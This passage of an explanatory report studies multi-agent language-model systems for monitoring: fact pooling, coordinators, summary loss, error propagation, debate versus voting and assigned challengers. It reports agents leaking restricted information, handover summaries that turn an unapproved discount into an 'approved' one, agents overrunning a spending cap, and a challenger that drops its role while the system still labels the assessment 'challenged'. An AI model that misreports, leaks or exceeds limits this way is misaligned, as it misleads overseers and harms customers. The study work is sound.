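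Sometimes agents need to share only their probabilities. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, a machine starts with an even chance of being faulty. Three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection result, which is right 75% of the time. Suppose the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1, and each agent's own sensor multiplies them by 7/3, which gives 7 to 1. Each agent therefore reports an 87.5% probability of a fault.

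A coordinator that multiplied the three sets of odds would get 343 to 1, or 99.7%, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. With this correction, two Qwen3.5 models matched the exact answer in all 32 cases. The correction works only if the private readings are independent once the machine's true state and the inspection result are known.

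Combining probabilities was less reliable when the answer depended on how the private facts fitted together. In a harder version of the connector task, it gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. The specialists' forms in the water example therefore need the evidence field as well as the confidence field, because the challenger could not have learned from a percentage for each sign that a heat wave might explain two of them.

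The pattern is similar with newer models on HiddenBench. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents in November 2026. Agents that exchanged answers and reasons for two rounds were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for agents that only forwarded their private facts. A full-information agent with an equal computing budget was right 94.2% of the time. When the group had all the facts plus the members' comments on them, accuracy was 88.1%, and in one discussion an argument misled even a member who had every fact.

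The gap after ordinary discussion is smaller for this model than for GPT-4.1, but it remains. He and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better. Forwarding every fact is also easy when each agent has only one, but a hospital specialist cannot forward every patient's record without recreating the overload the system is supposed to reduce.

### Specialists who know that they differ

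HiddenBench agents don't know that their information differs, but agents in a monitoring system can be told. For example, the network specialist's instructions can state that no other agent reads the access logs. This helps somewhat. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their facts differed, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen groups rose from 68.8% to 84.1% with a similar hint, but those groups also had an extra round of discussion, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the hint.

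Different information can even be an advantage, because agents with identical evidence tend to make the same mistakes. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes InfoDelphi, a system that deliberately gives each forecasting agent different evidence. The paper reports 74.1% accuracy before the agents communicated and 77.9% after they exchanged their reasons, compared with 65.9% for a method that combines forecasts from a crowd of models.

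But a specialist that knows it has unique information still doesn't know which part of it others need. In the Leeds example, the badge record matters only once the account signs in from Lisbon. The coordinator sees that sign-in and the badge specialist doesn't, so the coordinator should ask the badge specialist where the accountant was.

Chu and Shen tested this situation by giving one agent an error code and another a manual with 16 or 64 entries. Messages could total only 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent as much of it as would fit, the group was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the agent with the code sent it first and the other replied with the matching entry, the group was right in all 100 cases with both Qwen3.5 models.

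Asking first is not always necessary. When a more compact code let the agent send a whole 64-entry manual within the limit, the two methods did equally well. With 1,024 entries, the compact manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It found all 25 when it had more room to reason, and also when the agents asked first, which took 64 tokens of messages. A coordinator that can receive everything may therefore still do better with a precise question, provided it asks one. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than with the one-way method.

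### Choosing what to ask, and whom

Consilience, the method that Babu and colleagues proposed, tries to automate these choices. After every message it goes through four steps:

1. Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program uses these reports and the transcript to measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, the length of the discussion, and whether the group has become confident too early.
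2. A controller proposes a move. It can challenge the leading answer, ask for an explanation of a disagreement, ask for a new fact, or bring in an agent that has said little.
3. The program tries out all the available moves from the same point and scores the results. If the proposed move falls too far short of the best one, the program uses the best one.
4. The program picks a speaker. For a challenge or an explanation, it chooses the agent that disagrees most with the group. For the other two moves, it chooses the one that has spoken least.

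The agents vote when the discussion ends. Babu and colleagues tested the method on HiddenBench with 12 models: six sizes of Qwen3, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4, Mistral-24B, and DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Pro. Average accuracy was 83%, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the most accurate of the 12 when it had all the facts, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 100%. So a fairly recent model can still fail more than half of these tasks if nobody directs the discussion.

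The 83% came from a controller that followed fixed rules. Letting a language model choose the moves gave 80%, and a small trained network gave 77%. Removing the move that brings in quiet agents hurt results most, and removing the request for new facts also hurt them substantially. Removing the challenge made only a modest difference. In HiddenBench's own trials, dissenting agents helped some models and harmed others. On these tasks, finding the missing fact matters more than arguing about facts the agents have already shared.

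Babu and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to the third step. It limits how far a move is likely to fall short of the best available move on the program's own score for the discussion, but not how often the group reaches a wrong answer. The step also takes a lot of computation. With four agents and four possible moves, the program needs four trial messages and sixteen fresh sets of beliefs before it adds one message to the discussion. A monitoring system could copy the part that takes less computation, which is to track which specialists have contributed nothing to an assessment and ask them a specific question before the assessment goes out.

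### What summaries drop

A fact that reaches the coordinator can still disappear when the coordinator shortens its report. The shortened report usually keeps the main facts but often drops the words that qualify them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise work for the next agent in 36 invented scenarios. On a scale from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact), they separately scored how well the summaries kept facts the next agent needed, such as times and names, and qualifying phrases, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only".

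Under a 25-word limit, the facts scored at least 0.97 for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The qualifying phrases scored between 0.56 and 0.69, and 25% to 39% of them disappeared entirely. In a monitoring system, losing such a phrase could make an unconfirmed login look confirmed.

Agents are more likely to respect limits on who may see a fact when those limits are in a separate field instead of prose. Wang and colleagues tested how often the next agent revealed a private fact to the wrong audience. GPT-5-mini did so in 35 of 48 tests when the summary only made a vague request to "use discretion", but never when a field listed exactly who was allowed to see the fact. People had filled in those fields correctly, however, and when 30% of the entries were wrong, the model revealed the fact in 11 of 48 tests.

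Missing context can change a decision even if every sentence in the summary is true. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini shorten the management discussions in 300 quarterly company filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged each company's prospects as good, bad or neutral. Their judgments differed between the summary and the original 31.5% of the time, compared with 7% when they read the original twice, so most of the difference came from the summaries.

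Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Where the verdict had changed, putting the missing context back restored the original in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of random or routine facts. Asking the summarising model to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point cut the share of verdicts that changed to 21.2%, with summaries of almost the same length. In the water example, the heat wave is this kind of context. A supervisor who sees only "chlorine low, vomiting up, unknown login" gets a misleading impression, even though all three facts are true.

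A coordinator that favours the facts mentioned by the fewest specialists can save private facts that might otherwise be lost, but some of those facts may be misleading. Imel and colleagues tested this rule on 480 tasks in which the private facts were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. With two small models, it led to the right decision at least 90% of the time in classic hidden profiles, where the private facts pointed to the right answer and the shared ones didn't. When the shared facts pointed to the right answer and the private ones didn't, it led to the right decision only 18% to 40% of the time. Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision worked better on average, but much worse than the first rule on classic hidden profiles, because misleading facts can be relevant too. Success depended on whether the summary kept a fair balance of the evidence for and against each option.

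Names attached to facts can also mislead. In the same experiments, each line of the notes listed the agents who had stated that fact. The models gave extra weight to facts with many names, even though the experimenters had given those facts to everybody. Removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on classic hidden profiles from 72.8% to 97.2%. Provenance can still help, as it did for one of the models when the shared facts were the useful ones, but the record has to show whether the sources learned the fact independently.

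These losses can build up when a coordinator shortens its running assessment at every update. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines chains of handovers with six models from two providers. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it went away when each new summary drew on the original record. The coordinator in the water example should therefore write its afternoon assessment from the specialists' findings, not from its morning version.

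## When does a coordinator do better than one agent, and does it stop errors or spread them?

On HiddenBench, one agent with all the facts usually did better than a group that had to pool them. This raises doubts about the multi-agent design, because the simplest way to stop facts getting lost between specialists and a coordinator would be to let one agent read every stream. Whether that would be better depends on how the work can be divided, how many mistakes a coordinator catches or adds, and whether one agent can read everything.

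### Work that divides, and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same total budget of tokens, so a team couldn't win just by doing more computing. Besides a single agent, there were four kinds of team:

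- Independent agents never communicate, and a final step merges their answers.
- Under a coordinator, agents work on assigned parts, and the coordinator reviews and combines the results.
- In a team of equals, all the agents exchange messages and then agree on an answer.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other.

The table shows the average share of tasks that each arrangement completed. The last column gives the coordinator's result relative to the single agent's.

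| Benchmark | Single agent | With a coordinator | Best kind of team | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% (coordinator) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% (equals) | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% (equals) | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) | −19.2% |
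| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) | −50.3% |

The finance tasks gained most because they can be divided into independent parts. One agent can read the news about a company while another studies its regulatory filings and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft crafting, each item uses up materials and the next step depends on what is left, and all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent. Independent agents had the largest loss in the study, 70.0%, and completed 17% of the tasks. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

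Watching several streams is more like the finance tasks, but following up an alarm can be more like crafting. In the Leeds example, an investigator has to learn which system the intruder reached first before knowing where to look next. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation for dependent steps like these. One agent fixing a bug uses 100 tokens on each of three steps, or 300 in total. If three agents take one step each, the two handovers add 45 tokens apiece, raising the total to 390. The extra tokens bring no benefit unless one of the agents knows or can do something the others can't. So it may make sense to divide the watching among specialists and give each investigation to one agent.

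### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The better the single agent is, the less a team can add, and the team still has to use tokens on messages.

The figure comes from an equation fitted to the results, in which the benefit of adding agents is 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is how far the single agent's success rate is above average, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero when *b* is 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

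The statistical support for this finding is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The term in the equation for whether extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do better did not pass a strict test that allowed for having only six benchmarks. They call the finding their most robust because another term passed, but that term shows only that all arrangements do better on those tasks.

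Some more direct evidence comes from the two software benchmarks, where the 45% rule fitted 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, although each combination had only 20 tasks. The table also has exceptions, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. Teams of equals gained slightly on office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%, and a coordinator made results worse on command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34%. The models date from 2025, and stronger models pass 45% on more tasks, so the rule would now favour a single agent more often.

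The full equation predicts success only modestly, explaining 37.3% of the variation in combinations held out of the fitting (cross-validated R²). A version with 4 parameters instead of 20, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%, so all the measures of how the agents communicated added very little. The full equation was more useful for choosing between arrangements. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice.

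### Teams and single agents with equal time to think

Teams of agents often do better than single agents in companies' own tests because the teams do more computing. In 2025 Anthropic said a lead agent with several sub-agents had beaten a single agent by over 90% in its internal research tests. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic attributed most of the gain to the amount of computing, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

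In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, Tran and Kiela (2026) removed that advantage by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, which a model generates as it reasons before answering. The questions were multi-hop, meaning that answering one part depends on the answer to another. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of the person who designed a certain bridge.

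With 1,000 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 41.8%, and the five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. The team most like a coordinator with specialists, in which a planner splits the question among parallel workers, averaged 36.9%. With 10,000 tokens, that team averaged 39.9% and single agents averaged 42.6%, but the best kind of team almost matched the single agents at 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

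In theory, an agent with the full record can do at least as well as a coordinator that reads only the messages specialists write from that record, because the agent could write the same messages itself and reason from them in the same way. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full record and *M* the messages, then *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another.

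This argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't. Tran and Kiela made reading harder for one of the Qwen3 models by damaging the text they gave it. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of a team working in sequence. At 70%, the team was clearly better. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar subjects instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout, though by a smaller margin.

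A monitoring stream is mostly accurate text about things that don't matter, so the irrelevant sentences are the closer comparison. But the study added only a few sentences, far less than a day's network logs, and its agents had no search tools, so it doesn't show how one agent would cope with a real stream.

### How many errors get past the coordinator

A coordinator may still be worth having if it catches the specialists' mistakes. Banu's simplest model of this has *n* specialists working on separate parts of an assessment. Each makes an error with probability *p*, and the coordinator catches a share *d* of the errors. The assessment fails if any error gets through.

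An error gets through if a specialist makes it and the coordinator misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). So the chance that a given specialist's part is sound is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*). If the specialists err independently, the chance that all *n* parts are sound is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If five specialists each err independently 5% of the time and the coordinator catches none of the errors, the chance that at least one error gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If the coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, each specialist's rate of uncaught errors falls to 1.25%, and the chance that at least one gets through falls to 1 − 0.9875⁵, or 6.1%.

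| Specialists | None caught | Half caught | Three-quarters caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 11.9% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 39.7% | 22.2% | 9.5% |

Twenty specialists with a coordinator that catches three-quarters of their errors are about as unreliable as five specialists with no checking. Adding specialists therefore makes a system less reliable unless the checking also improves.

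A single agent that did all five parts of the work, with the same 5% chance of error in each, would also fail 22.6% of the time, so these figures don't show that one agent is safer than five.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran simulated office workflows with ten recent language models. In one workflow, agents passed along the status of a discount that a customer had requested. Errors arose during handovers in 96 cases, and the workflow stopped 60 of them (63%) before they reached the customer. In another, a relay agent passed specialists' answers to the employee who had asked. The specialists wrongly disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the relay stopped only three of those disclosures (4%). In the five-specialist model, a 63% catch rate would give a failure rate of 9.0%, and a 4% catch rate would give 21.8%.

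The coordinator can also make mistakes of its own, which the model leaves out. If it spoils a sound assessment with probability *a*, the chance of failure becomes

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If *a* is 5%, the chance of failure in the example rises from 6.1% to 10.8%. Even a coordinator that caught all the specialists' errors would leave a 5% chance of failure. If *a* were above about 18%, the system would do better without a coordinator.

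One of the discount cases shows how this can happen. In a meeting, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that limitation. The customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. Across all runs, the first written summary of the deal misstated the decision in 2% of cases, but the database entry that followed misstated it in 29%.

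### What the 17.2 measures

Error amplification is the ratio of a team's error rate to a single agent's on the same work. Kim and colleagues report 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These figures can't be ratios of task failure rates. The single agents already failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only about 1.9.

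The two figures describe errors at the trace level, meaning errors in the log of everything the agents write and do on the way to an answer. Kim and colleagues calculated the ratios from the tokens in these logs. An error in the log may never affect the answer, for example if an agent misreads a number but then corrects the mistake or never uses the number. Task-level error depends only on whether the final result is wrong, and the study's average success rates give very different ratios.

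| Arrangement | Average success | Task-level ratio | Trace-level ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| With a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while agents under a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent. The trace-level ratio is also a poor guide to choosing a team. It was much higher for teams of equals than for teams with a coordinator, yet teams of equals completed slightly more tasks. The ratio had no detectable effect of its own on success in the fitted equation.

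The 17.2 isn't the ratio in Banu's model either. There, *n* independent specialists can fail at most *n* times as often as one. The teams in the main experiments had up to four agents, so the model's ratio could not exceed 4. Banu warns against dividing 17.2 by 4.4 to infer how many errors coordinators catch. The result, 3.9, would imply about 74%, since that catch rate would cut a small failure rate to 1/3.9 of its size. The 75% in the example above is likewise just an assumption.

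Factual errors are a better measure of whether checking works. Kim and colleagues found that the three kinds of team whose members could check each other's work made, on average, 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more than single agents. A coordinator helped most with forgotten context, such as a fact that an agent needed but had stopped using. These errors occurred at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% with independent agents. The difference was smaller for numerical errors, at 18.3% and 23.2%. So coordinators do stop some errors, but a reduction of about a quarter is well below three-quarters.

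### When specialists make the same mistake

Banu's formula assumes that the specialists make errors independently, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on similar models all fail on the same inputs.

A coordinator that finds errors by comparing reports can miss mistakes the specialists share, even though the formula, taken literally, would make shared mistakes look like an improvement. If five specialists always went wrong on the same days, an error would occur on 5% of days instead of 22.6%, but all five reports would be wrong on those days. The coordinator would see no disagreement, so it would catch none of these errors.

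The damage from shared errors is easiest to see when specialists are supposed to confirm each other. Suppose three specialists check the same fact, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the coordinator goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each specialist's errors have a common cause, such as a date format that the model misreads, so all three are wrong together 1% of the time. The majority is then wrong 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before, even though each specialist is just as accurate. If they shared every error, the majority would be wrong 5% of the time, the same as a single specialist.

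Using different models, the obvious remedy, lowers performance if some of them are weaker. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Under a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers without a coordinator gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger members.

Using different models doesn't help if they all read the same faulty source, which is one reason findings need provenance. Ma and colleagues list this risk as "false corroboration from shared provenance" but did not test how often it happens.

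### Should one strong agent read everything?

In most of the evidence so far, one agent that reads everything is more accurate than several agents with a coordinator, except when the work splits as cleanly as the finance tasks. But in both Kim and colleagues' study and Tran and Kiela's, the single agent was allowed and able to see everything, which may not be possible in a monitoring system.

Access rules are a good reason to use separate specialists instead of one agent, provided that software enforces the separation. A hospital may be unwilling, or legally unable, to give patient records to an agent that also reads a water company's network logs. Separate specialists can respect such a rule, but only if they don't pass on restricted information. In the relay workflow that Ma and colleagues tested, restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialists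 could have checked what that person was allowed to see, but didn't in any of the 90. When the experimenters changed the software so that a record of the person's permissions was sent with the request, there were no leaks in 20 new runs, and the agents still answered the question every time.

Volume is another reason to use a coordinator. If a model can take in a million tokens at once and the streams produce 50 million a day, a single agent would have to read them in at least 50 batches, summarize each one, and combine the summaries. A coordinator does much the same, with the same risk of dropping the detail that mattered. A strong agent could search the streams instead of reading everything. That works well once it knows what to look for, as it would after the login from Lisbon, but less well for noticing the first odd event.

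A coordinator can also save time when parts of a job don't depend on each other. In Banu's example, a supplier assessment needs legal, security and cost reviews that take 8 minutes each. One agent needs 24 minutes. Three agents working at once need 8, plus 2 for a coordinator to assign the work and combine the results, so they finish 2.4 times as fast.

By late 2026, coordinators were running far larger teams than those Kim and colleagues studied, which had at most nine agents. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the model Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. In another project, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

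In Banu's model, 1,000 agents that each err 5% of the time would need a checker that catches 99.9% of their errors to keep the chance of failure at 5%. A program that checks proofs can do that, because it rejects every invalid step. Running an operating system also exposes many of its faults. No such program checks whether a city's water is safe, so these projects are weak evidence that a monitoring system could have 1,000 specialists.

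A coordinator can also save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup in which Fable 5, an expensive model, plans the work and hands it to agents running on the cheaper Sonnet 5. On a web research benchmark, this setup reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance at 46% of the cost. That could be a good trade for a system that runs all day. But it isn't clear that the coordinator should always get the strongest model. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator.

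### When everything passes through one agent

One bad decision by the coordinator can undo good work by the specialists. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, agents had to choose someone to review a contract. Only one reviewer could see the company policy that showed what was wrong with it. In 149 of 240 runs, the workflow sent the contract to somebody else, favouring reviewers who expressed confidence over the one who had the evidence. Those reviews were less likely to find the problem. Of the changes tested, removing time pressure reduced these mistakes the most. This is discouraging for monitoring, because the coordinator has to choose quickly when an alarm is urgent.

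A simpler danger is that the coordinator crashes. The supervisor then receives nothing, which looks the same as a quiet day. The system should therefore send a regular signal that the coordinator is still running, and specialists should be able to send urgent findings straight to the supervisor.

Removing the coordinator wouldn't solve the problem, because then nobody may be keeping track of the whole. Ma and colleagues also simulated a company whose service agents could each give an unhappy customer a small credit. Each agent had its own limit, but these limits added up to more than the overall cap, so the total could exceed the cap even if every payment was within its limit. The agents could look up earlier payments, but the total still went over the cap in 47 of 60 runs. After a repair to the workflow's controls, it stayed under the cap in all 20 new runs. Ordinary software can enforce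 a rule as clear as a spending cap more reliably than a language model can.

Later checks can also keep a coordinator's mistakes from spreading. Of the 240 contract reviews, 149 went to the wrong reviewer, but the full chain of failures reached final approval in only 6.

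## Does an assigned challenger make AI agents more accurate?

The challenger is one of those later checks, because it examines the coordinator's assessment before the supervisor acts on it. How much it helps depends on the job it is given. Experiments offer little support for an agent told only to disagree. The case is better for agents that compare claims with their sources or look for missing facts, but researchers have tested those less thoroughly.

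### Arguing, checking and searching

A challenger can do different jobs, which catch different mistakes. In the water example, it searched for something nobody had considered and found the heat wave. It then argued that the coordinator should not have treated low chlorine and vomiting as independent signs. It could also have opened the sensor log to check that the chlorine really was at 0.2 mg per litre.

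| Job | What it could catch in the water example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing against the conclusion | The coordinator multiplied signs that may share a cause | A false reading, if the reasoning from it is sound |
| Checking claims against sources | The form gives 0.2 but the sensor log has 0.5 | The heat wave, because every claim in the draft is true |
| Searching for evidence nobody sought | The heat wave, or a work order that explains the 02:14 login | A mistake in the arithmetic |

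An agent needs only the draft to argue against it. Checking requires access to the evidence, and searching requires tools and some idea of where to look. Arguing is therefore the easiest job to set up, and most of the experiments have tested that.

### Debate against voting

Many of these experiments use debate among equals, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. No agent is assigned to challenge the others, but any agent can object, so debate is a reasonable test of whether exchanging arguments improves an answer. The group's final answer is usually the majority's, so any improvement could come from the arguing or from the voting.

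Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, separated the effect of debate from that of voting. They gave five copies of a small language model questions from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In one arrangement, they took the majority of the copies' first answers. In the others, the copies debated for two, three or five rounds before the vote.

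| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best debate run through a central agent | 66.7% | 60.9% |

Debate usually beat a single agent, but voting without debate beat every form of debate on average, with exceptions such as the medical questions, on which debating Qwen agents did slightly better than voting ones. Longer debates tended to be less accurate. When all the Qwen agents could read each other's answers, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

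Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that can be pictured as urns of coloured balls. Suppose each agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, the agent sees all five agents' answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. A lucky round can raise the share of right balls to 80% and an unlucky one can lower it to 30%, but on average the agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale.

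Voting without debate does better because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, the urn model gives 66.7%, because all five have been influenced by the same answers and their mistakes are no longer independent.

An important limit of the model is that every answer adds one ball, however good the argument behind it. The model therefore leaves out a challenger's purpose, which is to give a reason strong enough to pull the others towards the truth. To measure how much such a pull could help, Choi and colleagues used the known correct answers to freeze any agent that got the answer right, so that the others couldn't talk it out of it. After five rounds, the Qwen agents' accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, well above the result for voting. Real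 systems don't know which answers are right. Two practical substitutes, which nudged agents towards the majority's answer, raised debate's accuracy to about 76% at best, still just below plain voting.

Other comparisons are similarly discouraging. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods. But the agents in Choi and colleagues' tests all had the same information, whereas specialists in a monitoring system each know something different and so have more to tell each other.

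### Talked out of the right answer

Freezing right answers helps so much because agents often abandon them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority answers of ten three-agent groups before and after two rounds of debate, on three benchmarks. The groups were made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in different combinations. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest loss, from 40% to 28%, was in a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was in the group with one agent of each kind.

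When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it, and agents that held out in the first round were more likely to give in during the second. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

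A coordinator with a sound assessment can end up in the same position as that lone agent when a challenger objects. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be harder to sway. Even so, it would be safer for a coordinator to revise its assessment only when an objection identifies a specific error or a new fact that a third party can check. Under that rule, the coordinator could revise its draft because of the heat wave, but not because a challenger complained that it sounds alarmist.

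### One dissenter in four

HiddenBench provides a more direct test because Li and colleagues varied how many agents in each group of four were told to take an adversarial stance. Each agent held a private fact that the group needed. With GPT-4.1, one dissenter raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but a second lowered it to 34.2%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, one dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

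The effect of dissenters also varied among the other models. GPT-5-mini agents never found the right answer without a dissenter, but reached 36.1% accuracy with two or three. GPT-4.1-mini did best, at 58.3%, when all four agents were dissenters. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was 66.7% accurate without a dissenter and did best with three, at 77.8%.

Li and colleagues think dissent helps groups that agree too early and disrupts groups that already work well together. This makes sense because a dissenter doesn't know the right answer and can only attack whatever the group prefers. GPT-4.1 groups usually preferred a wrong option, so an objection kept the discussion open until an agent mentioned a fact such as the fire or the dam. Gemini-2.5-Flash groups usually preferred the right option, so most objections were arguments against it. The effect must also depend on how easily a model gives in to objections,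 since Flash-Lite also started with fairly high accuracy but lost much less of it.

Accuracy here is the share of agents that choose correctly, so part of the drop could come directly from the dissenter voting against the right answer. But if the one dissenter were always wrong and the other three agents performed as before, Gemini-2.5-Flash would have fallen only to 66.7%. The rest of the drop came from agents that were not told to dissent.

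The experiment was small, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages. It seems to have used only three tasks. All the results except GPT-4.1's are multiples of 1/36, which suggests nine groups of four for each setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash's high starting accuracy also depends on those tasks. On the 18 tasks of a later test, it was right only 17.3% of the time in ordinary discussion, and a dissenter might well have helped it there. So a designer has to test whether a model benefits from dissent on the kind of work it will do.

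Whether agents supply facts with their objections may matter more than how many object. On those 18 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash did far better with Exchange-then-Decide, which required every agent to give facts along with its objection.

### When the facts favour the other side

An agent can also stop challenging while the system still lists it as the challenger. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system that rates political statements. One model must criticise each statement, another must interpret it charitably and a third must stay neutral. All three receive a fact-check report. A separate model, Mistral Large, then read what they wrote and judged which role each had actually played.

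Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critic, stayed critical in all 22 runs where it gave a statement the lowest rating for factual quality, and in 78% of the 72 runs where it gave the next rating up. It never stayed critical in the 54 runs where it rated the facts positively. One statement was that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a view with broad support among economists. The critic defended this statement in two of five runs.

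The charitable role failed in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended every statement whose facts it rated positively and none that it rated as selectively distorted. Dietrich rewrote the instructions to ask for the valid core of each statement, even if the fact-check contradicted the statement. That raised Claude's compliance on statements it rated neutral from almost nothing to 51%, but made no difference for the distorted ones.

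The pattern is probably less absolute than it looks. The same agents played the roles and rated the statements, and a model that agrees with a statement is likely both to rate it highly and to defend it. There were only 30 statements in each language. Mistral Large seemed better than Claude at staying charitable (67% against 39% in English), but it was also the judge.

A challenger may be right to drop its role when the facts are against it. It should report when it finds an assessment sound, and if it had to object anyway, it might make something up. The harm comes when the system marks the assessment as "challenged" and the supervisor assumes someone tried hard to refute it. A challenger that defers to a fact-check will also miss any mistakes in it. It would be better to ask the challenger which checks it made, what it found, and what the best remaining alternative is, because it can answer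 those questions honestly whether the assessment is right or wrong.

### Checking claims against their sources

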